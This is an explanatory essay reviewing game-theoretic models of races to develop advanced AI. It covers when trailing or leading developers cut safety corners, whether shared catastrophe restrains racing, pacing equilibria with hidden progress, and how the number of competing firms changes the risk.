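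Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patent is worth 100, one step costs 4 and two steps cost 10, and the leader is one step from the finish. If the firms draw level at the finish, each has an even chance of getting the patent. In equilibrium, the trailing firm sprints, taking two steps at once, 12% of the time and otherwise quits, while the leader takes two steps 80% of the time. The trailing firm wins only about 1% of these races, but the possibility that it will sprint keeps the leader moving fast. As firms learn of each other's progress sooner, the gap that a trailing firm can close unnoticed shrinks towards zero. AI companies' internal models are often ahead of their public ones, so a trailing company may be able to make some progress unnoticed.

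Whether a lead is large enough also depends on more than distance. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) model two players who take turns paying for progress towards a finishing line. For each player, they work out the greatest distance from the finish that it could cover in one move without paying more than the prize is worth. They then work out the greatest distance from which it could reach that point without overpaying, and so on back to the start. Comparing the two sets of distances shows who will win. The winner depends on how much each player values the prize, how impatient it is, how efficiently it turns money into progress, and how far it has to go. A player that is behind can make its rival quit if it values the prize much more than the rival does. By the same logic, a trailing AI company with cheaper computing power could discourage the leader.

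Once the rival has given up, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had never had one, which should be good for safety.

Uncertainty makes the effect more gradual. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows. In a related model in Vickers's thesis, where a player wins by getting a set number of stages ahead, effort drops sharply once either player takes the lead, but neither stops completely.

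A company that loses one race may still win the next. Vickers modelled a series of patents and found that the lead could change hands when competition for customers was mild, but that one firm could pull steadily further ahead when it was fierce. A trailing company that expects the lead to change hands has a reason to stay in business and not gamble on the current race.

### Less effort does not mean less danger

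In these patent models, "effort" means spending, and a discouraged company could spend less on everything, including safety. The behavioural evidence also suggests treating effort and risk separately. Kassab and Xie (2025) found in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* that average effort was highest among tied players, whereas in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often.

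Discouragement makes a race safer if the discouraged developer leaves or stops releasing risky systems, but a second prize can prevent that. If staying in the race has a cost of 5 for the developer that is far behind, and quitting forfeits the second prize, any v above about 3 keeps it in, but careful work becomes the better choice only at a v of about 57. Between those values, the second prize leads the developer to take a gamble that it would otherwise have abandoned. The gamble adds little danger in this case because the developer wins only 3% of the time, but the danger could add up with many such developers.

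### When a trailing player deploys early

A trailing developer can also stay in the race but hold back its technology until it is safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when a developer would do this, using a game between two states that want a strategic advantage from a new technology, such as an AI weapon.

Each player has one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version that its knowledge allows, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level, it has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. Each player loses 1 if there is a disaster and e if its rival wins, where e represents enmity and is always less than 1.

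Suppose the leader is at level two and the trailing player is at level one. The trailing player has only one version to deploy, and that version carries the full risk because it is at the limit of the player's knowledge. If the trailing player reaches level two, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. In one of Stafford and colleagues' illustrations, the chance that an attempt causes a disaster is 11% at the limit of a player's knowledge and 1% one level below it.

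What happens depends on enmity multiplied by p, where p is the chance that deploying a level-one version ends the race, whether in victory or disaster. Stafford and colleagues proved the following pattern for certain ranges of risk and speed of progress, and their simulations suggest that it holds more widely:

| Enmity × p | What the trailing player does | Which race is riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Waits | Neither, because nobody deploys before mastering the technology |
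| Medium | Waits until it catches up, then deploys the safer version | A tie |
| High | Deploys at once | A race with a gap |

The line between low and medium enmity can be calculated by supposing that two players are level and both are waiting. Each has an even chance of mastering the technology first, so the expected loss from waiting is e/2, where e is enmity. If a player instead deploys the weaker version, which has a chance p of ending the race and a chance δ of causing a disaster, then a race that ends with this attempt has a δ/p chance of ending in disaster. Deploying is better when δ/p is less than e/2, which means that e is greater than 2δ/p. If δ is 1% and p is 13%, the players stop waiting once enmity exceeds about 0.15.

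A player that is behind needs a stronger reason to deploy, because it faces the full risk. Both enmity and p have to be high enough. A player that hardly minds losing won't deploy however good its technology is, and even a bitter enemy won't deploy technology that has almost no chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues compare the players to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level are unlikely to cheat if they might be caught, and those far behind give up. A runner who is only moderately far behind can still win, but only by cheating.

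The leader may respond by taking more risk too. If it expects its rival to deploy something dangerous, it can gain by winning before the rival causes a disaster. That motive disappears when a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. Stafford and colleagues still found the same overall pattern in that case, because the reward for winning remains.

Safety research can also bring a cautious trailing player back into the race. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both players always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the trailing player can hold back in equilibrium, and above 20% the leader can as well. A safety improvement that lowers the chance per attempt from just above 17% to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements reduce the overall risk, because both players are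 already deploying.

When there are several equilibria, these results describe the least risky one, so real players could end up in a riskier one. The model also assumes that staying in the race costs nothing, so no player quits to save money. Stafford and colleagues expect that if a player could end the race by pulling far enough ahead, corner-cutting would be greatest when its rival was close to giving up.

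Much of this could apply to companies. They also choose between releasing a system now and studying it for longer, and Stafford and colleagues note that technology firms face similar dynamics. The main difference is enmity. For a state, a nuclear war would usually be far worse than coming second in one technology. A company that has borrowed heavily to win might go bankrupt whether it causes a disaster or loses the race, so its enmity could be close to 1 even if it bears its rival no ill will. A company with other profitable businesses has much less reason to gamble.

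### Trading restraint for knowledge

The leader could also make it worthwhile for a trailing rival to stop racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, examines when two states would keep such a bargain without anyone to enforce it.

In the model, both states can pay for research, which sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both. One discovery will eventually turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race, but nobody knows in advance which one. Under the pact, the trailing state does no research. Each time the leader discovers something new, the leader hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, sharing stops and they go back to acting as rivals.

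If only the leader experiments and it shares its discoveries, it is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the trailing state gets a steady supply of knowledge without paying for research. There are also fewer accidents, since only one side is experimenting and the discoveries it shares have already been tested.

Whether both sides want the pact depends on the gap. Stafford and Trager plot an example in which research costs 1 per period, each discovery is worth 0.9 per period, and the breakthrough gives the winner 1 and the loser −4 in every later period. Both sides want the pact only when the gap is two discoveries. At a gap of one, the trailing state has too good a chance of winning to stop. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect".

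If the penalty for losing the race is 1 instead of 4, there is no gap at which both states would accept the pact. The trailing state would now accept it at any gap, but the leader would not share anything because it has too little to fear from a race. Higher stakes make the leader willing to share to avoid a race in this case, although they usually make races worse.

The Goldilocks effect also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. It occurs when that value is moderate, so that even a state far behind would keep researching unless it got something in return for stopping. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a state that is far enough behind stops with or without a pact. If they are worth a great deal, both states keep researching however large the gap between them.

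A leader could pay the trailing state not to race instead of sharing knowledge with it, but payment can fail where sharing knowledge works. While the trailing state isn't racing, the gap grows until that state can't catch up and the leader no longer needs to pay. The trailing state foresees this and would resume racing before the payments ended. The leader foresees that too, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the trailing state close enough to punish the leader for breaking a promise.

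The pact can hold despite some secrecy. Even if the leader can't tell whether the trailing state is doing research, the trailing state may not gain by cheating when the breakthrough is far off or accidents would do a lot of harm. If the trailing state can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals. This arrangement can collapse through bad luck, since a leader that finds nothing new for a while may run out of discoveries to share.

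Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Many states without nuclear weapons objected to an early American and Soviet draft that would have barred them from getting the bomb and given them nothing in exchange. The final version promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. But the treaty is weak evidence for the model, because some states also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, and some studies found that civilian assistance made states more likely to seek weapons.

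Companies differ from states in ways that both help and hinder such a pact. They can sign contracts that a court will enforce, so a leader could promise payments that it can't later stop, which makes the argument against money much weaker. But competition law often forbids rivals to agree that one of them will stay out of a market. A leader might prefer to let the trailing company use its model over the internet without revealing how the model works. Stafford and Trager mention this option, but it would probably fail in the same way as money, since the trailing company would learn little and fall further behind. A company outside the pact could also win the race, in which case the leader would have given away its discoveries without securing first place.

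### Which gap is the most dangerous?

The models differ on whether a close race is worse than one with a clear leader, mainly because they differ on how much a small lead helps. Roussel and colleagues found that the temptation to sprint is greatest when two states are nearly level, and the same is true in *Racing to the Precipice* when capabilities are public. A tiny lead decides the race in *Racing to the Precipice*, and a modest lead also helps a great deal in the low-uncertainty cases that Roussel and colleagues plotted. In Stafford and colleagues' model, players can win from behind, so a moderate gap is the most dangerous when enmity is high.

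Both results can occur in the invented example at the start. A developer that is level with an equally careful rival wins half the time, so haste is worthwhile only if it raises that chance above 70%. It won't if the race depends heavily on luck, so both developers stay careful and the risk is 2%, well below the 10.4% of the race in which the developer behind is hasty. If a small lead is decisive, both developers are hasty and the risk is 30%, higher than with any gap in the example. If a rival is so far behind that it quits, the risk returns to 2%.

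If a small lead nearly guarantees victory, a race is therefore most dangerous when the developers are level. Otherwise, the greatest danger comes from a developer that is too far behind to win by working carefully but close enough to win by cutting corners on safety. No one has measured how far behind that is for AI companies, and the distance would differ between a company that needs to win and one that can survive in second place.

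It also matters whether a trailing developer's system can cause a disaster before the developer wins. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, danger depends only on the most advanced system. In the equilibrium with pacing, the trailing firm therefore races to catch up and adds no risk until it does. If weaker systems are dangerous too, a distant rival that keeps releasing them is a threat even though it will probably never lead.

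These differences make it risky for third parties to try to change the gap. Stafford and colleagues note that when a trailing state is ready to gamble, third parties could make the race safer by helping either the trailing state catch up or the leader pull away. They warn against treating this as a general rule and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. A rival that is too far behind to be a threat becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up, so help that stops halfway could leave it at the most dangerous distance.

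## Does a disaster that would hit everyone hold the race back?

The answer depends on what a developer expects to happen if it holds back. If a rival would then run the same risk anyway, holding back protects nobody, so even an enormous disaster is no reason to do it. If the rival would hold back too, or if the danger depends on the developer's own speed, a larger disaster is a stronger reason to hold back. Two recent papers reach opposite conclusions mainly because they differ on these points.

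### How the loss cancels

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026), David Tan models a game between two states that can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. The game ends as soon as one state deploys AGI. Tan also applies the result to any other race with a concentrated prize and a shared disaster.

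Deploying costs I. The system is safe with probability s, and a safe system is worth V, of which the second player gets a share f. A disaster costs each player D, whoever caused it. The expected payoffs are:

- deploying first: (1 − f)sV − (1 − s)D − I
- coming second: fsV − (1 − s)D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − s)D, is the same in both lines. It cancels when a player compares them, and deploying first is better whenever

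V > I / ((1 − 2f)s).

D doesn't appear in this condition, so the players deploy at the same point whether a disaster would cost them a little or everything.

A player that deployed only when it expected a net gain would use a different condition, V > (I + (1 − s)D) / ((1 − f)s), which does contain D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In that range, a player deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects to lose more by coming second.

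Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the second player gets no share:

| Cost of a disaster to each player | Deploying first beats coming second if V is above | Deploying is worth more than nothing if V is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 |

The region widens as the disaster grows because the second threshold rises while the first stays the same. A worse disaster turns deployments that would have been worthwhile into bad ones, without stopping them or making anyone deploy sooner. Even the second threshold is too low for the two players combined, because each counts only its own loss. When each player would lose 100 in a disaster, their combined expected payoff is positive only if V is above 62.5.

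Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightens everyone, would do little by itself to slow the race. It might convince players that D is larger than they thought, but D cancels out of his formula. The probability of a disaster doesn't cancel, so a warning shot could still slow the race by making a disaster seem more likely. If it convinced the players that a system had only a 40% chance of being safe, the first threshold would double from 12.5 to 25, because the winner would be less likely to collect the prize.

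### The outcome that the comparison leaves out

When V = 25 and D = 100, which is inside the suicide region, deploying first is worth −10 and coming second is worth −20. But if neither player deploys, both get 0, so a player would wait if it were sure its rival would too.

Tan assumes that the rival won't wait. His model describes a race already under way, in which "the opponent's acceleration is the default". The case for deploying depends on this assumption. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys if the player holds back. Deploying is worth −10 and holding back −20q, so deploying is better only if q is above 50%. If a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, deploying is worth −190 and holding back −200q, so q must be above 95%. For a loss of 10,000, q must be above 99.5%.

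The size of the disaster therefore stops mattering to a developer only if its rival is certain to deploy. If there is any doubt, a large enough disaster is a reason to hold back, though the doubt may need to be substantial when the disaster is small.

Tan contrasts his result with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that can retaliate normally isn't attacked if it holds off from striking first. Waiting is worth about 0 in that case, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. This corresponds to q = 0 in the example. Tan also accepts that the result changes if reliable monitoring shows that a rival can't deploy for a long time, because the leader can then wait until deployment is worthwhile in its own right. As the rival gets close, the leader is again under pressure to deploy first, and a trailing player that sees the leader about to finish may release an unsafe system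 to avoid losing.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider two countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived danger of acceleration, both tend to accelerate. When the danger outweighs the advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

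An example with invented numbers shows why the risk of a shared disaster may or may not hold the race back. Finishing first is worth 100 and finishing second is worth 40. Two players that choose the same strategy have equal chances of finishing first, while a player that accelerates alone finishes first 80% of the time. If either player accelerates, both bear an expected loss of 30 from a possible disaster.

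| | B keeps to the baseline | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the baseline** | A gets 70, B gets 70 | A gets 22, B gets 58 |
| **A accelerates** | A gets 58, B gets 22 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

Accelerating raises a player's chance of finishing first by 30 percentage points, which is worth 18. If B keeps to the baseline, A gains 18 by accelerating but incurs the loss of 30, so it does better to hold back. If B accelerates, A bears the loss of 30 whatever it does, so it does better to accelerate and gain the 18. Tan's cancellation therefore occurs only when B accelerates.

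If the expected loss were 10 instead of 30, accelerating would be the better choice in both columns and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. When the expected loss is above 18, the game has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both accelerate. Game theorists call this kind of coordination game a stag hunt or trust dilemma. In the stag hunt story, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone, so each should hunt the stag only if they trust the other to do the same.

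Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the moment before a race begins, when the players can still choose whether to cooperate. But players can often still slow down after a race has begun. Accelerating changes what each player expects of the other, but doesn't by itself change the payoffs in the table. Tan's reply is stronger if one player is about to deploy something that can't be undone, because the other then has no time to respond.

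*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works out how likely a disaster must be for restraint to become an equilibrium. In its model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. A side that wins safely gains W, and the loser loses the same amount. A disaster costs each side D. If only one side builds, its expected payoff is sW − (1 − s)D, where s is again the chance that its system is safe. This is worse than the 0 it would get from pausing if the risk of disaster, 1 − s, is above

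W / (W + D).

If a disaster would be exactly as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint makes sense only when the risk of disaster is above 50%. If the disaster would be nine times as bad, a risk above 10% is enough, and if it would be 99 times as bad, a risk above 1% is enough. The post uses these thresholds to answer the claim that mutual restraint makes sense only for people who think disaster is more likely than not.

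How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this crossover point, but it does affect how much the two sides must trust each other. If the risk is 20% and a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning is good, pausing is the better choice when the rival is more than 44% likely to pause. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, that threshold would rise to 62%. A developer that especially fears losing can therefore prefer a joint pause but still build because it doubts that its rival will pause.

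The result also depends on how much decision-makers value winning. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that someone who expects to die of old age without superintelligence, and to live almost indefinitely with it, may value a fast win very highly. For that person, W could be close to D even though a disaster would kill everyone.

Other work on states reaches similar conclusions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence tempting also make it extremely dangerous, so states face a trust dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma and finds that accumulating existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation. These results make restraint possible for purely self-interested players but don't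 make it likely, because it is still an equilibrium for both to accelerate.

### Does a developer's own speed add to the danger?

In the table above, the danger is the same whether one player accelerates or both do. The forum post likewise assumes that only the first superintelligence matters. If instead each side's system has an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster, the risk is 36% when both build. If winning is worth W, losing −W and a disaster −9W, then building when the rival builds is worth −3.24W, while pausing is worth −2.6W.

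Pausing is now the better choice whatever the rival does. The post's author notes in a comment that this can happen when a loser's system is also dangerous. The loss no longer cancels because the player can avoid part of it, though not the part its rival causes.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing adds to the danger in other ways. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it, so they make less progress on safety at every level of capability. Tests that reveal a dangerous system are also of little use to a developer that can't risk falling behind by stopping. And racing leaves societies less time to pass laws and negotiate agreements, processes that AI can speed up only to a limited extent.

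They conclude that racing is generally in no actor's own interest, including the likely winner's, and illustrate this with payoffs in which only the order matters. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1 because of the danger, and racing alone to 3 because the first to build AGI may not gain lasting dominance if rivals are close behind or can steal its work. Finally, they raise mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation and possible deterrence.

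In their first step, they subtract the danger from the payoff for mutual racing but not from the payoff for racing alone, so the prisoner's dilemma remains, with a worse result. The other two steps, a smaller prize and larger benefits from cooperation, remove the dilemma. A reader who doubts both could therefore accept much of what they write about danger and still think that racing is the better choice. If they had also subtracted enough danger from the payoff for racing alone, as the forum post does, the dilemma would have disappeared without the other two steps.

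Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race whatever the other side does. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. In 2025 they saw no real race to AGI between the United States and China, partly because governments had invested little in the most advanced systems. In a 2026 paper with Matthew Rendall, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they still judge that China doesn't appear determined to race to superintelligence.

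This evidence is about governments and is less reassuring for companies. Abraham and colleagues describe technology companies as racing to develop AGI and open about that goal. A company therefore has more reason than a state to expect its rivals to continue, at least if it slows down without any sign that they will follow.

### A race in which firms can slow down

In the models so far, each firm makes a single choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September 2026, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let two firms change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability, A, is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold, X, is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed, g, which is below full speed.

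The danger depends on d, the distance of the leader's capability above the threshold. A hazard is the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. In the model, it is

- λ(d) = 0 if d is zero or less
- λ(d) = λ₀ + φ(d) if d is above zero.

Here λ₀ is a possible jump in the hazard as soon as the leader passes the threshold. The function φ starts at zero and may rise with distance, though never at an increasing rate. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival with capability A₂ earns profit at the rate

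exp(αA₁ − βA₂).

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if both advance equally. Each firm considers only its own profit, discounted at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two sets of strategies. Under the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing profile, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance at its speed, g. If level firms are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up while the leader chooses when to stop and wait.

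### Three levels of danger

Suppose both firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If both pace instead of racing, each loses α(1 − g) of profit growth from its own progress but gains β(1 − g) because its rival also slows down. The net loss to each is (1 − g)(α − β), but both avoid the hazard. Joint pacing is better than joint racing if the hazard is larger than this net loss.

Suppose the rival always races, and the firm is ahead and on the threshold. If the firm slows to speed g, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. It still gives up α(1 − g), but the rival doesn't slow down in return. Slowing down alone therefore benefits the firm only if the hazard is above the higher figure, α(1 − g).

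These comparisons use a constant hazard. When the hazard rises with distance, the model replaces it with an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make endless racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising one.

In one of the paper's examples, with rates restated per year, a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Firms discount future profit at 30% a year, and safety advances at half of full speed.

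| Effective hazard | In the example | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 10% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% a year | Pacing, but not racing |

When the hazard is low, two firms tied at the threshold can't keep to a joint pace forever, because either can abandon it and race. The firm that does so faces the same danger as if both were racing and earns at least as much, since its rival can't be further along than the rival would be at full speed.

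A hazard in this lowest band may still add up to a large risk over time. At a constant 4% a year, two racing firms have a 55% chance of a disaster within 20 years. They race anyway, partly because they heavily discount distant profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to society.

In the middle band, the leader slows down if it expects the rival to pace after catching up, and races if it doesn't. In the paper's example, the effective hazard is 9% a year, and the leader is on the threshold with a lead of one year's progress. If the leader slows to half speed, the rival needs two years to close the gap. Racing at once is worth about 3.45 years of the leader's current profit. Slowing down is worth 3.70 if the rival will pace after catching up, but only 3.40 if it will keep racing.

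Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. The prospect of a shared disaster then restrains the race even if the developers don't trust each other. Tan's model can't produce this result because it assumes that the danger is the same whichever player deploys and that waiting can't delay it.

### Why the leader waits and the trailing firm does not

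Catching up raises the trailing firm's profit without adding to the danger. If the trailing firm slowed down, the gap would widen and the leader would have more to lose by waiting. The trailing firm is in much the same position as a player in Tan's model, since its own restraint wouldn't make a disaster less likely. The leader's speed sets the danger, so the loss from a disaster still affects how fast it chooses to go.

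If the hazard is constant above the threshold, a leader already above it either stops at once or never stops. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the leader can also race for a short time before stopping. Racing protects its lead and increases profit, but also raises the danger and lengthens the wait for safety to catch up. The leader chooses the stopping distance that maximizes its expected payoff, then waits there until the threshold or its rival reaches it.

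A pause doesn't remove the danger from systems that already exist, which limits how long firms will wait even when pacing is an equilibrium. Suppose, in the example, that the firms are level and the hazard above the threshold is a constant 9% a year. They pause together only if safety will catch up within about 15 months. If it will take longer, they race, because during a pause they would still face the danger but earn no extra growth. A higher hazard makes them willing to wait longer, but never more than about three and a half years. At very high hazards, they expect a disaster before safety catches up, whether they pause or race.

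The threat of a shared disaster is thus better at keeping firms near the threshold than at bringing them back once they are far beyond it. The model may exaggerate this difference because its firms can't withdraw a dangerous system or reduce its capability. It also assumes that safety research moves at a fixed speed, although in practice a firm that paused could move staff and computing power into that research.

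Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises with distance beyond the threshold, because patient firms care more about the greater danger later in a race. But when the hazard rises steadily from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost at full speed, because the firms then move beyond the threshold so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up.

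### Hidden progress

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a case where a firm deploys its internal progress after a fixed lag. A system earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it.

In the middle band, the pacing agreement holds because each firm threatens to race from then on if it discovers that the other has sped up. The lag delays that response, so a firm that secretly moves from pacing to full speed gains a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it can't recover the lost ground because neither firm can exceed full speed. A longer lag makes the lead larger and cheating more attractive.

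The firms can tolerate a much longer lag when the danger is greater. With the rates in the example and a constant hazard of 6% a year above the threshold, pacing holds only if the lag is at most about ten and a half months. At 9%, the limit is about six years. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff of 5%, and it can hold at any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff of 10%.

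Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by letting an outside evaluator track it. This helps most when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. The calculation assumes that both firms know how long the lag is and can recognise cheating when they see it. Recognising it would be harder if progress normally came in irregular jumps.

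### When developers disagree about the danger

Each model above has assumed that the players agree on the risk. If each thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's, a shared disaster can speed up the race. With no share for the second player, Tan shows that deploying first instead of second is worth

s₁V − I + D(s₁ − s₂),

where s₁ is the chance that the player's own system is safe and s₂ is the chance that the rival's is. The loss D no longer cancels. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", the value to the player of keeping a less careful rival from deploying.

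Suppose a developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%. Deploying costs 10, as before. If a disaster would mean a loss of 50, the value at which the developer deploys falls from 12.5 to 6.25, and if the loss would be 100, it deploys at any value. Greater fear of a disaster therefore makes the developer more willing to deploy. Both developers can reason this way, although at most one can be right that its system is safer. Tan sees such reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. On this account, a warning shot would speed up the race.

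This argument also holds only if the rival is likely to deploy. By deploying, the developer creates a 20% risk of disaster. If it waits, the risk is 30% times the chance that the rival deploys. Fear of a disaster is therefore a reason to go first only if that chance is above two in three. Below that, it is a reason to wait, even if the developer is right that its rival is careless.

Developers may also disagree about how risky the technology is for everyone, and one that thinks the risk is low can start a race that the other would have avoided. In the forum post's model, suppose that a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning is good. Developer A puts the risk at 5% and B puts it at 20%. A's estimate is below the 10% crossover, so A builds regardless of what B does. B would pause if A did, but it can't expect A to pause, so it builds too.

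In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a worried leader can do a little more. If it thinks the hazard is 12% a year, it slows down even against a rival that thinks the hazard is 3% and always races. But if it leads by one year's progress, the less worried firm overtakes it after only two years and then determines the level of danger for both.

New evidence about the risk therefore affects the race most when it reaches the least worried developer. Raising B's estimate from 20% to 50% would change nothing if A still put the risk at 5%. Raising A's estimate above 10% would make a joint pause possible. B would also have to know that A had changed its mind, because with an estimate of 20%, B pauses only if it thinks A is at least 44% likely to pause. Abraham and colleagues similarly expect states to keep accelerating until coordination rests on common knowledge of the danger, meaning that each side knows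 the risk and knows that the other knows it too.

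## Do more competitors make the race more dangerous?

Most of the models so far have two players, while the AI industry has more. In *Racing to the Precipice*, going from two developers to five usually raised the risk. Later models give conflicting results, mostly because they make different assumptions about what an extra developer brings. A newcomer may take staff and processors that the others would have used, or it may bring its own. The newcomer also changes how much each of the others gains by going faster.

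### The same resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger part of the total into speed. AGI then comes sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster when it comes.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An industry has 120 units to spend, divided equally among its firms. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and its safety level is its own safety spending divided by 50. Winning safely is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and a disaster costs every firm 100. In equilibrium:

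| Firms | Budget of each | Share spent on speed | Safety level | Value of AGI to the firm that builds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 20% | 96% | 92 |
| 3 | 40 | 25% | 60% | 20 |
| 4 | 30 | 27% | 44% | −13 |
| 6 | 20 | 29% | 28% | −44 |

Total spending on safety falls only from 96 to 85 as the number of firms rises from two to six. Most of the added danger comes from splitting that money six ways, since each firm has to make its own system safe. Firms would avoid some of this danger if they shared their safety findings.

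The assumption of a fixed pool is more reasonable for resources that are scarce in the short run, such as advanced chips and experienced researchers, than for money, because a new company often brings new investors.

### Racing for a goal with negative expected value

The last column turns negative when the number of firms rises from three to four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found a similar critical market size in their own model. Once the number of firms exceeds it, a firm goes from expecting to gain by reaching AGI to expecting to lose, but it races anyway.

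Wioletta Dziuda, one of the paper's three authors, gave the reason in an article from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). A disaster hits a firm whether or not it took part, so while others race, the firm "may as well participate" and hope to win. In the example with four firms, a firm expects a payoff of −45 if it stays in and −56 if it drops out. All four would get 0 if nobody built AGI. Tan's "suicide region" has the same logic, but in this paper the number of firms helps determine whether the industry is in it.

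According to UChicago Harris, this may explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe, ask for regulation and still invest billions. A firm caught in such a race can want a rule that binds every competitor for selfish reasons.

The cutoff also matters for policies that limit resources such as computing power. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the chance that AGI causes a disaster reverses at the cutoff. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because, as Dziuda puts it, firms have room to pursue both safety and capability. In a crowded industry they make it more dangerous, presumably because firms there race mainly in response to each other and more resources make every rival faster. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce this risk in a crowded industry but increase it in a concentrated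 one. The example above is too simple to show this reversal.

### Could two rivals be worse than ten?

Polborn, a coauthor of that paper, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found that a race is most dangerous with two competitors and that adding more makes everyone more careful.

In this model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they cause a disaster that hits everyone. The danger depends only on the least restricted technology. A player that is more careful than its rivals therefore becomes less competitive without reducing the danger, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level of restriction.

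Suppose N players are level and one loosens its restrictions by 1%. Its chance of winning rises by about α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, where α is the decisiveness of the contest. The fraction (N − 1)/N² is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten, because a small step is less likely to put a player ahead of many rivals than ahead of one. The main harm to a player from a disaster is its own death, which is equally bad however many rivals it has. As long as the prize is worth no more than survival, adding players reduces the gain from recklessness by more than it reduces the loss.

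The table gives the risk of disaster in the safest equilibrium when the prize is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a disaster, and risk rises in proportion to looseness.

| Players | Risk when α = 3 | Risk when α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

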